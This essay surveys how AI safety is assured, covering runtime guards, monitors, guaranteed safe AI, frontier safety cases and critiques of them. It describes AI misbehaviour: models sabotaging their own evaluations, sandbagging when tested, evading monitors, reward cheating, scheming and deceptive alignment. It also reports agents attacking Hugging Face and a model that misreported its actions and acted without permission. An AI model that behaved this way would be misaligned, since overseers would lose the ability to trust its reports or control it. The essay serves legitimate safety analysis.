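Safety-critical software needs strong assurance, and Winther and Fredriksen see no easy way to provide it for a powerful model. Research from the early 1990s showed that testing alone is not enough. Mathematical proof would be better, but in practice nobody can apply it to deep neural networks with many parameters. Engineers are left to restrict the AI by choosing a simpler technique that they know how to assure, imposing rules on what the model may learn, or having a runtime guard check each output and discard any that breaks a rule.

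All of these restrictions, including the guard, give up some of the benefit of using AI. Suppose an AI controller in a chemical plant finds an unusual combination of valve settings that is safe and saves a tenth of the energy. If the guard's rules are based on how the plant is usually run, the guard will reject the new settings, so the AI can never do better than the guard's designers thought possible. If a process changes slowly, engineers can have the guard watch the state of the plant instead of the AI's commands. The AI can then try the unusual settings, and the guard takes over only if the temperature or pressure nears a limit.

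### Systems that stay safe without assurance of the AI

Winther and Fredriksen's first example is a modern car, which uses cameras and image analysis for several functions. They do not count adaptive cruise control or blind-spot warnings as safety functions, because a separate collision-avoidance function manages safety. AI can therefore make the driving smoother without anyone having to show that the AI is safe. Lane keeping and collision avoidance are safety functions, but they argue that neither needs AI. Simple rules can trigger the brakes using radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. To stay in its lane, the car could follow a signal from a cable under the road, much as simple robots follow a painted line.

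This example explains the reasoning well, but the car is impractical because someone would have to lay cable under every road. The paper itself mentions autonomous driving as a case where AI may be the only realistic option. It also leaves out how people interact with AI. A driver who gets used to blind-spot warnings may stop looking over her shoulder, which makes a missed warning much more dangerous.

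Nuclear power stations and railways are better examples because they already work this way. A reactor has a separate trip system that shuts it down, and railway signals go to "stop" when the equipment detects a failure. If an AI ran such a system badly, it would cause unnecessary shutdowns. Winther and Fredriksen call this a reliability problem, which usually needs much less rigorous assurance than a safety problem.

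Winther and Fredriksen describe how to add AI to a plant that already has an ordinary control system and an independent safety function. Engineers keep the old control system and add the AI and a monitor. In every control cycle, the monitor checks how the plant is responding and selects the AI or the old controller for the next cycle. The safety function stays the same. According to Winther and Fredriksen, the new safety argument only has to show that the AI and the monitor cannot interfere with the safety function. Because that argument doesn't depend on how the AI works, the AI may even continue to learn during operation.

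But the argument also has to cover how often the plant needs its safety function. Suppose a trip system fails once in 10,000 demands. With one demand a year, the plant can expect an accident about once in 10,000 years. If a badly behaved AI raises this to 20 demands a year, the expected frequency becomes one in 500 years, even though the trip system hasn't changed. The monitor and the old controller are meant to limit the number of demands, so safety depends partly on them.

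The second design is for a plant with no independent safety function, where the old controller has kept the process safe as part of its normal work. The engineers have to support three claims: that the monitor will detect trouble and hand over control before the plant becomes unsafe, that the old controller can keep the plant safe from that point, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can stop it from doing so.

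Whether the monitor can hand over in time depends on how fast the process changes. A tank might become unsafe above 90°C but never warm by more than 1°C a minute. If the old controller can take five minutes to stop the rise, the monitor has to hand over by 85°C, which is easy to arrange. A car is harder to protect. If a handover takes one second, a car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 30 metres in that time, and the backup may then have no safe action left.

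The guard also needs its own hazard analysis. On the Airbus at Warsaw, a simple check in ordinary software blocked the spoilers and thrust reversers when the crew needed them to stop the aircraft on a wet runway, so doing nothing was not the safer option. A guard that rejects unsafe commands is useful only if it can replace them with something safer.

### From perception to everything

Bloomfield and Rushby arrange AI-enabled systems by how much of the system is AI, from "AI just does perception" to "AI does everything". As the share of AI grows, developers tend to rely more on making the model trustworthy, which Bloomfield and Rushby think usually provides little credible assurance. An outside check also has less to work with.

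A self-driving car is near the perception end, since AI interprets the camera images and conventional engineering does much of the rest. Ordinary software can keep the car inside a geofence (a boundary drawn on a map) or apply the emergency brakes, to take two examples from *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024). Checking whether the AI has correctly identified what is on the road is harder. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that nobody can assure the accuracy of a world model built from machine-learned perception. A guard that has to distinguish a child from a blowing plastic bag will probably need AI as well.

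The next category is systems built for one purpose that AI makes possible, such as logistics. Engineers can work out from the purpose what harm the system might do and how dependable it has to be. They can often derive a test from it too, because many answers are hard to find but easy to check. A program of a few dozen lines could confirm that a delivery schedule puts every parcel on exactly one van, overloads no van and gives every driver the legal rest breaks. It needs no information about how the AI produced the schedule. Bloomfield and Rushby still want several layers of defence, partly because complex systems can fail through interactions between their parts.

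Some products consist of little more than a general-purpose language model. Their developers often expect to prevent harm by training or instructing the model. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that everything a language model produces is a "hallucination", since otherwise it would be a search engine over its training data. Training suppresses many of the harmful hallucinations but cannot remove them all, because there are huge numbers of defects and each is rare. Ordinary software can check some of the output, for instance by running a test suite on a program the model has written. Engineers can also probe for bias by running the model several times with slightly different inputs, such as the same job application under different names. Checking much of the rest requires another AI system.

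At the far end, a general-purpose model with a few instructions does almost any task a person does at a computer, and may press buttons or make bookings. Often nobody can write down in advance what a correct result would be, and users recognize one only when they see it. Some of the harm at this end comes from competent answers to harmful requests. If someone asks for help with a campaign to spread discord before an election, a check for mistakes would not stop a competent answer.

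### The arithmetic of a guard

For a given use of the system, an unsafe output gets through if the AI errs and the guard misses the error:

P(unsafe output) = P(AI errs) × P(guard misses the error, given that the AI erred)

If the AI errs once in 1,000 uses and an independent guard misses one in 1,000 of those errors, the rate of unsafe outputs is one in a million. If the guard shares the AI's blind spots and misses one in 10 of its errors, the rate is one in 10,000. A service with 10 million daily uses would let through about 10 unsafe outputs a day with the first guard and about 1,000 with the second.

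The second factor is easy to get wrong because it covers only the cases in which the AI has erred. A developer might test the guard by planting unsafe outputs evenly across all kinds of input, find that it misses one in 1,000, and use that number in the calculation, even though the AI's real errors are not spread evenly.

Suppose one input in 100 is hard, perhaps because of fog, and the AI errs on a tenth of the hard inputs and never on the others. Its overall error rate is one in 1,000. Suppose the guard also misses a tenth of unsafe outputs on hard inputs and none elsewhere, and that it misses one in 1,000 in the developer's test. Multiplying the two rates, the developer would expect both to fail together on one input in a million. They actually do so on 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 of inputs, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. This can happen even if the AI and the guard share no code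 or data, as long as the same inputs are hard for both.

Components can also share failures because they use the same camera or learned from the same data. Two products from different suppliers may be built on the same general-purpose model. Even separate teams can misunderstand a requirement in the same way, and then the guard will approve the error it should catch.

Engineers reduce shared failures by building the guard differently from the system it checks, an approach called diversity. Radar works in fog that obscures a camera's view, so a radar-based guard can help when image recognition is weakest. A guard in ordinary software avoids the defects of machine learning, just as the hard-wired system at Sizewell B avoids the software defects of the computer it backs up. If the guard has to be AI, a separate team can build it with different data and a different type of model.

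Diverse systems do not necessarily fail independently, though. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands will fail together once in 100 million only if their failures are independent, and that engineers cannot validate this assumption. Confirming the joint rate directly would take enough trials to observe events that happen once in 100 million, and a guard is attractive largely because nobody can run that many. A safety case that multiplies the two rates should therefore state how much the result would change if the guard missed, for example, one in 10 of the AI's errors.

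False alarms also make guards less useful. If the AI errs once in 1,000 uses and the guard wrongly objects to one correct output in 100, then roughly 10 of every 11 objections are false. Staff who see this will be tempted to override the guard, or to loosen it, which makes it miss more real errors.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most demanding form of outside checking would replace the guard's rules with a proof or a calculated limit on the risk. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) use the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of research programmes with this aim. The 17 authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They argue that passing many tests cannot justify high confidence in a dangerous system, and compare AI to early bridges. By the figures they cite, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed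 within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought failures below 0.4% a decade.

The approach has three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, including how uncertain that description is. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier establishes that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model. It might produce a complete proof or an upper bound on the probability of failure. The AI can remain a black box because the verifier only has to show what the AI's outputs will do.

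Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose specification is a "rulebook", a set of driving rules in order of priority. The world model covers the car's own parts, the weather and the behaviour of other road users. Developers would write some of the model by hand and learn the rest from data. During a journey, monitors check that the model's assumptions still hold. If the assumptions no longer hold, a backup system takes over with a smaller set of core rules and weaker assumptions about the road. This resembles Winther and Fredriksen's second design, except that a proof would support the claim that the main system obeys the rules.

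The authors rank possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. The scale for verifiers goes from no quantitative guarantee, at level 0, to a proof that a person can read, at level 10. Ordinary test suites are near the bottom. The strong guarantees that the authors want begin at level 8, with methods that can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour they have not yet covered.

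A guarantee of this kind is only as good as the world model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan that provably meets the specification for n steps will meet it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 10,000, this lower limit is about 99% for 100 steps, 90% for 1,000 and 37% for 10,000. The actual probability may be higher, but because the guarantee weakens with each step, the researchers consider letting an AI run for only a limited time before somebody verifies it again.

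Critics object that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every other approach to safety also relies on assumptions about the world, usually without writing them down. This is a strong answer, since a reviewer can challenge a written assumption. They also argue that if an AI can plan well enough to be a serious danger, accurate world models must be possible. That is less convincing, because a verifier can't use a model inside an AI unless people can extract and check it. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a model of human behaviour may have to give up either accuracy or clarity. They suggest describing a range of things people might do and verifying the AI against all of them, which is sound but may rule out most useful actions.

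Bloomfield and Rushby call guaranteed safe AI "speculative". They doubt it because they think nobody can assure a world model that depends on machine-learned perception, and a car's verifier would need such a model to identify what is in front of the car. The approach looks most promising where the model needs to cover only a small part of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to translate programs between programming languages with a proof that both versions do the same thing, and to build DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such proofs would be valuable even if nobody ever produces one for a household robot.

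### When nobody can define a correct answer

Outside checking works if somebody can say what the checker should look for. Many people now use AI for writing, research and advice, where there is no agreed test of correctness. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, using the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm can depend on many facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. If developers substitute something easier to measure, a capable AI may learn to satisfy the measure while giving bad advice. To assess the advice itself, the checker has to be an AI with broad knowledge and judgement, so developers again have to trust an AI, which outside checking was supposed to avoid.

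Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such checkers will often involve more AI, and they call for research on AI-based checkers that are "diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". This is a reasonable aim where checking is much easier than doing the task, because developers can train a narrow checker and measure it on cases with known answers. Greater reliability is hard to demonstrate elsewhere. For example, showing that a checker of medical advice is more reliable than the adviser requires a large set of cases in which experts agree on the right advice, and such sets hardly exist for open-ended questions.

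A partial solution is to check what the system does with an answer. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that engineers can define a car collision, even though nobody can define correct recognition of every object. Likewise, no program can judge whether an AI assistant has planned a good holiday, but a few lines of ordinary code can stop it from spending more than £800 or booking a ticket without the traveller's approval. The traveller may still get a disappointing holiday, but these checks limit the most serious loss. They don't help much if the answer itself does the damage, as when a patient follows bad advice at home.

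Bloomfield and Rushby also want model suppliers to give companies that build on their models access to assurance documents and to interfaces for attaching external checks. That would help the hospital with its rented model.

### Doubts about alignment and general intelligence

Much research on frontier models tries to align them, or make them pursue the aims their developers intend. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that aligning opaque models is "an intractable problem" and that effort should go into systems that stay safe without alignment. In October 2025, they also doubted that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was near, because it "requires real intelligence" and current technology was far from that. They wanted policymakers to concentrate on systems only slightly more powerful than those of the time, which people could already misuse or rely on too much. Even if an AI did threaten society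 as a whole, they expected the effective responses to come from outside the system.

Dalrymple and colleagues share part of the first doubt. They wrote in 2024 that extensive research on the problem had produced nothing convincing, and they took this as a sign that it is fundamentally hard. That does not necessarily mean the problem is intractable.

The forecast about general intelligence is less certain, because progress can be abrupt. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy, language models scored close to zero in 2020, and OpenAI's o3 scored over 75% at the end of 2024. The puzzles cover only a narrow sample of what people do, so a high score does not amount to general intelligence. But policymakers who plan only for models slightly better than today's could be unprepared if other abilities improve as quickly.

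If AI progressed faster than Bloomfield and Rushby expect, the case for guards around a reactor or a drug pump would be no weaker, because a trip system works the same way however clever the controller is. But more systems would probably fall at the "AI does everything" end of the range, where outside checks are weakest. The designer of a guard also has to know what the system is for, and people use general-purpose models for many tasks for which no engineer has ever built a guard.

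## The view that developers must argue for the safety of the model itself

Nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose model, so nobody can fit a limit to each use the way a hospital can fit one to its own infusion pump. Some researchers therefore want the company that trains a frontier model to argue that the model itself is safe, before it is put to any particular use. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies frontier models, have drafted templates for such arguments. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, now says it should have something similar before it continues to train its most advanced models.

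Suppose a model could give a beginner substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen. Even if a hospital used the model safely to draft advice on doses, and every other customer was just as careful, the beginner would still get that help through an ordinary chat window. The developer is best placed to discover the ability before release and address it for all users at once.

Harm can also occur before a model has customers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. There was no deployer who could have described an operating context or built a guard. Buhl, Sett and colleagues had already argued in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that frontier developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. By development they mean designing and training a system, fine-tuning it (training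 it further for particular behaviour) and adding safeguards. They do not put this duty on companies that build products on someone else's model.

### Two frameworks from 2024

Much of the later work builds on Buhl and colleagues and on *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues. Clymer's group focuses on catastrophes, which it defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, and sorts the possible arguments for safety into four types.

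In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if someone wanted it to. In a control argument, the developer claims that the model might be able to cause a catastrophe, but the measures around it would prevent one. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model could cause a catastrophe but can be relied on to behave as intended. For systems too advanced for people to judge, Clymer and colleagues suggest deferring to AI advisers that have proved credible.

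These arguments get harder to support as models become more capable. A developer can support an inability argument with tests that the model fails. To support a trustworthiness argument, the developer needs evidence of how the model will behave in untested situations, including ones where misbehaving would help it finish its task.

Buhl and colleagues consider a wider range of hazards, such as help with making weapons, and take "safe enough" to mean that the system does not pose unacceptable risk. They note that deployment can range from giving access through the developer's servers to publishing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. This choice affects which safety arguments the developer can make. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a user. Once it has published the weights, it can do neither and has to rely much more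 on what the model cannot do.

Feakins and colleagues note that two prominent statements on AI safety research, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, take their definitions of a safety case from these two papers.

### How an inability argument works

The most fully developed example is a template for cyber risk, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include AISI researchers. Its top claim is that the model does not have capabilities that pose an unacceptable cyber risk. Since nobody can test that directly, the template divides it into claims about risk models, which are accounts of how harm could occur. In one, a beginner might use the model to carry out an attack that used to require an expert, and in another, the model might devise a kind of attack that defenders have never seen. The top claim follows if the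 developer can show that the risk is low in each risk model and that the list leaves out nothing important.

The developer then derives proxy tasks from each risk model. Testers cannot test a model on a real electricity grid, so they give it exercises on practice systems that require the same skills. They must also choose the test conditions, such as which tools the model may use, how many attempts it gets, and whether it works alone or helps a person.

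The inference from the results has three premises:

1. A model that could carry out the real attack could also do the proxy tasks.
2. The testers gave the model a fair chance to do them.
3. The model failed.

If all three are true, the model cannot carry out the attack, just as someone who cannot swim a length of the pool cannot swim the English Channel. But success on proxy tasks is little evidence that a model can carry out the attack, since someone who can swim a length may still be unable to swim the Channel. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties on severe risks, says that some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous level of capability, but that passing them does not establish that a model has reached that level.

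The first premise is weak if the model could cause the harm in another way. For example, a model that cannot find a flaw in a computer system might still persuade an employee to reveal a password. The testers need a good account of the possible routes to harm, so the argument again depends on the list of risk models.

The second premise is hard to establish because people keep finding ways to get better results from a model after its release. Someone may write better instructions, connect the model to other tools or run it many more times than the testers did. For example, a model that succeeds once in 50 attempts will usually look incapable if the testers try it five times, but an attacker who runs it 500 times can expect ten successes. A model that recognises that it is being tested might also do worse on purpose.

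OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do in real use. An inability argument needs an upper bound, so the developer also has to argue that any abilities the tests missed would still fall short of the dangerous level. One way is to test the model on tasks well below that level. Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) describes "early warning" evaluations of this kind, which are meant to trigger before a model reaches the capability threshold. This leaves some margin if the testers have underestimated the model.

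### What happens when the model passes

In the same document, Anthropic said the cleanest argument that the models of the time would not cause a catastrophe was probably that they were unable to. It was already preparing for when that argument would no longer hold.

This has now happened in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model that has reached High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. As an example of the abilities involved, a model at the highest of the three cyber tiers in the *Frontier Governance Framework* might plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

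On 7 August 2026, OpenAI paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra until it could meet stricter security requirements. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that internal evaluations had suggested the model might reach the Critical level. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity. It began a limited release two days later.

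The designation does not by itself prove that Astra could carry out every attack in the definition, because OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold when it could not rule out that the model had the capability. But an inability argument requires ruling that out, so it no longer works for Astra and cyberattacks. It may still work in other fields. A model can be very good at finding flaws in software and still be of little use to someone trying to make a pathogen, so a developer has to make a separate argument for each field.

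Once a model is capable enough, the developer has to argue that safeguards keep it safe. OpenAI limited Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In such a case, the developer has to argue that people who would misuse these abilities cannot get access to them, using evidence of how well the restrictions withstand attempts to bypass them.

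A control argument does much the same for harm that the model might do on its own initiative. It still depends on an inability, since the developer has to show that the model cannot get past the monitors, and a more capable model might be able to. In the second of OpenAI's three tiers for loss of control, a model can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, even when monitors read its written reasoning. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, but they suggest that both the inability argument and the control argument could fail within a few generations of models.

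Anthropic's sketches describe a hypothetical developer in this situation, which cannot rule out three forms of sabotage by its model. The model might damage the organisation that uses it, for instance by adding subtle flaws to software. It might hide its abilities or motives until after release. Or it might undermine the oversight of AI, perhaps by giving a dangerous model good marks when asked to evaluate it. The model could also sabotage the tests meant to show that it would not commit sabotage, a problem Anthropic calls a recursive challenge.

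One of the sketches relies on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The developer looks for internal patterns that go with deception or harmful plans and monitors them during use. To check the method, it deliberately builds misaligned models and tests whether the patterns appear whenever they misbehave. It never trains the main model on these patterns, since that could teach the model to hide them. This would be much better evidence than good behaviour alone, but it assumes that deliberately created misalignment resembles any that might arise unintentionally. Anthropic said that none of its sketches fully dealt with the risk of sabotage, and presented them as hypothetical examples to guide research.

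Evidence about a model's behaviour can still stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it sometimes acted without asking permission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes this in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. Doing badly on such tests is a good reason to hold a model back, but doing well is weaker support for releasing it, because the model may behave differently when nobody is testing it.

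### What OpenAI wants before training continues

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives guidelines for safety arguments that begin well before release. OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model may learn to get its rewards by cheating. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

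The guidelines do not yet set out a finished argument, but their practices imply several claims. One is that training does not reward bad behaviour. To support this claim, the developer would review its training data, by hand and with AI agents, and examine earlier runs for signs that models had cheated. It would also adjust its grading to penalise models for exploiting the test.

Another claim is that the developer can tell how well aligned the model is. According to Mowshowitz's list of the guidelines' headings, the evidence for this includes alignment evaluations and stress tests under worst-case conditions. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set a level at which this blocks further progress. This is sensible because the more often a model recognises the tests,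 the less reliable its good results are. OpenAI also advises against letting automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning. If graders penalised suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to leave it out, and the developer would lose a useful source of evidence.

The developer also has to show that people would notice a problem and could stop the run. OpenAI wants reliable records of what agents do, live monitoring, and alerts that reach someone on call. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the affected run should pause automatically.

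The guidelines on management are closer to traditional safety engineering. Several senior people review the safety case, including the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run. The executives in charge of training are accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. The guidelines also call for a "pre-mortem", in which staff imagine that a run has gone wrong and try to explain why. This exercise gives people who disagree with a decision a chance to raise defeaters while the developer can still act on them.

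OpenAI also wants developers to be able to trace what they have used a model for. If a model turns out to be misaligned, it may already have written training data for other models or graded their work, and the developer may have to undo the effects.

The last part of the guidelines covers investigations after something goes wrong. Twelve days earlier, OpenAI had published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a procedure for tracking and disclosing misaligned behaviour, with six reports from the previous six months. Mowshowitz would go further and count any attempt at misbehaviour as an incident, even if safeguards prevented it or the model abandoned it. His proposal makes sense for the same reason that aviation investigators study near misses. If developers record only successful attempts, they will learn about a dangerous tendency late.

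### Review at each stage

The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside the company or by the public. OpenAI described its approach to the rest on 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It said it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

OpenAI distinguishes three stages: research, internal deployment for employees' practical work, and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. At each stage, the company asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it has access to.

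The argument changes between stages. During research, OpenAI is least sure that the model is aligned, so it relies mainly on isolating and monitoring it. As the model gets broader access, more of the argument depends on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. The evidence has to change too. A test of whether the model can escape its isolated environment is highly relevant during research, but it provides little evidence about whether an employee can safely give the same model access to her files.

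OpenAI measures how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, which it calls monitorability. This kind of evidence is useful throughout. A model that writes down its intention to cheat before doing so is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. A developer that relies on monitoring should measure monitorability again for every new model, because a monitor that worked well on the last model may miss more unsafe behaviour on the next.

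### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Other developers have made similar commitments, though the details change often. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's policy at the time, which required an "affirmative case" about models that pursue misaligned goals. The case had to identify the most immediate risks and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. Google DeepMind required a response plan when a model reached an alert threshold, and the plan went to bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council for approval.

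Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 around documents called Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company also dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A safety argument has less force if the company may go ahead even when the argument fails.

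Companies have still slowed down at times. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), from the Greek outlet InfoCom, reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision had nothing to do with any incident. It also describes OpenAI's proposal for shared limits, which would require companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a set level of capability. Shared rules would reduce the pressure on a careful company to go ahead just because a less careful one might.

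### The objection from safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan wrote their critique before OpenAI published its guidelines. They examined the safety cases that frontier developers and AI safety researchers had proposed. They started from the usual justification for safety cases, that they have worked in industries such as nuclear power. That justification holds only if the techniques that made them work there also carry over to AI.

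Feakins and colleagues mainly object that the proposed cases justify a release after the fact. A developer trains a model, tests it for dangerous behaviour, finds none, or too little to matter, and concludes that the model is safe to deploy. They compare this with aviation, where engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and would not accept that it was safe merely because it had not crashed in tests.

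AI developers can predict less from a design than aircraft engineers can, so their safety arguments have to rely more on tests. But evidence from development can still help where tests are weakest. For example, if a developer removed detailed material on pathogens from the training data, it would have some reason to expect the model to fail at dangerous tasks that nobody had thought to test.

Feakins and colleagues also find mistakes in how the arguments are structured. The cyber template attaches evidence directly to the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. If the evidence were that a model failed all of 40 exercises, for example, a reviewer would want to know why those exercises represent novel attacks and why failing them shows inability. The template makes arguments of this kind explicit elsewhere, but the omission here is serious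 because the step from failed tasks to low risk is the one most open to doubt.

Another objection is that a developer that looks only at catastrophes could miss the early signs of one. Clymer's definition covers only harms that reach billions of dollars or thousands of deaths. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a lower limit, including risks of a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Feakins and colleagues raise the case of a model that pursues a badly specified goal. If the same fault causes small losses in one place and could cause a disaster in another, a safety engineer would record it as a hazard from the start.

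Some of these problems may come from inexperience. Feakins and colleagues say that none of the frontier safety-case research they cite had been formally peer reviewed. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, would rather have developers collect and report evidence of risk than write safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting that evidence throughout development.

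### Their own example

Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety case for a frontier model as an example of what they want. They use Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that connects each claim to the reasoning and evidence below it. The top goal is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They support it by examining two hazardous events. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The other is the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

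For each event, they divide the argument into controls during development, at deployment and after deployment, and attach evidence to each goal. A reviewer can see from the diagram whether the developer did anything about weapons knowledge during training or relied only on filters on the finished product.

Their example of weapons risk shows the reasoning step by step. A model's ability to help with weapons comes partly from its initial training data, which is too large for the developer to remove all the relevant material. The developer therefore trains the model on people's ratings of its answers, which makes harmful answers less likely but does not prevent them all. To reduce the risk further, the developer adds deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Finally, someone in charge decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

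This is clearer than a list of test results, and it makes one person responsible for the decision. In the example, Feakins and colleagues say that the person may accept the risk of increased sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which is a side effect of training on ratings. But they do not estimate how likely the model still is to help with a weapon, which is the number the person most needs.

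The same difficulty affects deceptive alignment. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that used deliberative alignment to reduce the rate of scheming (covertly pursuing other aims) from over 10% to under 1% in tests. They treat the remaining scheming as a risk that a developer might accept. A rate of 1% would mean 10,000 cases in a million similar situations, and whether that is acceptable depends on what the model could do in each case.

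They suggest that the ALARP principle can help when even a tiny chance of human extinction would make the severity look infinite. It is hard to see how, because no cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite harm. Someone would first have to decide what probability of catastrophe is tolerable, as HSE did for industrial accidents.

### How far the new guidelines answer the objection

OpenAI's 2026 documents address the complaint about timing better than the others. The company now wants documentation before a training run continues, long before release, and it reviews the model again before employees and the public can use it. It also plans to continue this work after training by tracing a misaligned model's effects and investigating incidents. Feakins and colleagues had asked for many of these measures.

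The September guidelines still leave gaps early in development. They apply to reinforcement learning, which starts after the developer has chosen the model's design and put it through initial training on huge amounts of text. Those earlier steps affect what the model knows about weapons and whether people can read its reasoning. Similarly, an offshore operator that began its safety case after building the platform would have missed the chance to move a pipeline when doing so cost least.

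Separate reviews could also weaken the overall argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025) for dividing the case into parts such as a "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage affect all the others. The same problem could arise with OpenAI's three stages. Reviewers might tolerate some deception during research because the model is well isolated. Once the model moves to internal deployment and has wider access, that decision is no longer justified, so the next reviewers need to know about it and reconsider it.

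The guidelines do less to supply the missing arguments. Mowshowitz thinks they are a good list and would like developers to follow them, but he doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He is right that a list of good practices is not yet an argument. A developer could review its data, run its stress tests and get every signature without anyone explaining how low the risk needs to be or why these steps make it low enough. The *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer. In it, OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold, which in effect means identifying defeaters in advance.

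Even a good safety argument needs a reviewer who is free to reject it. OpenAI's guidelines give a veto to its own executives, who may want the training run to succeed. In November, OpenAI said that its internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Offshore operators, by contrast, must convince a regulator. Reviewers in frontier AI also lack common requirements to check against, which Feakins and colleagues consider one of the field's biggest gaps. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. It could supply those requirements, but it would be founded by the companies whose models it was meant to judge.

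## The view that safety arguments mislead and independent analysis should come first

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that confirmation bias affects safety arguments long before a reviewer sees them. People who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, usually find some, and give less weight to evidence that it isn't. Even honest, competent engineers do this. Leveson wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, and to start early enough for their findings to change the design.

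The difference affects where people look. In the X-ray example, an engineer who has to show that the tool is safe will count the collapsed lungs it flagged. An engineer who has to find out how it could hurt someone might watch the radiologists at work.

Leveson had studied a case in which a reassuring safety analysis left out a real hazard. With Clark Turner, she wrote *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), about a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, partly because of software faults. In its 1983 safety analysis, the manufacturer had put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. It had also left out any remaining programming errors, on the grounds that testing had already reduced them.

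### The Nimrod safety case

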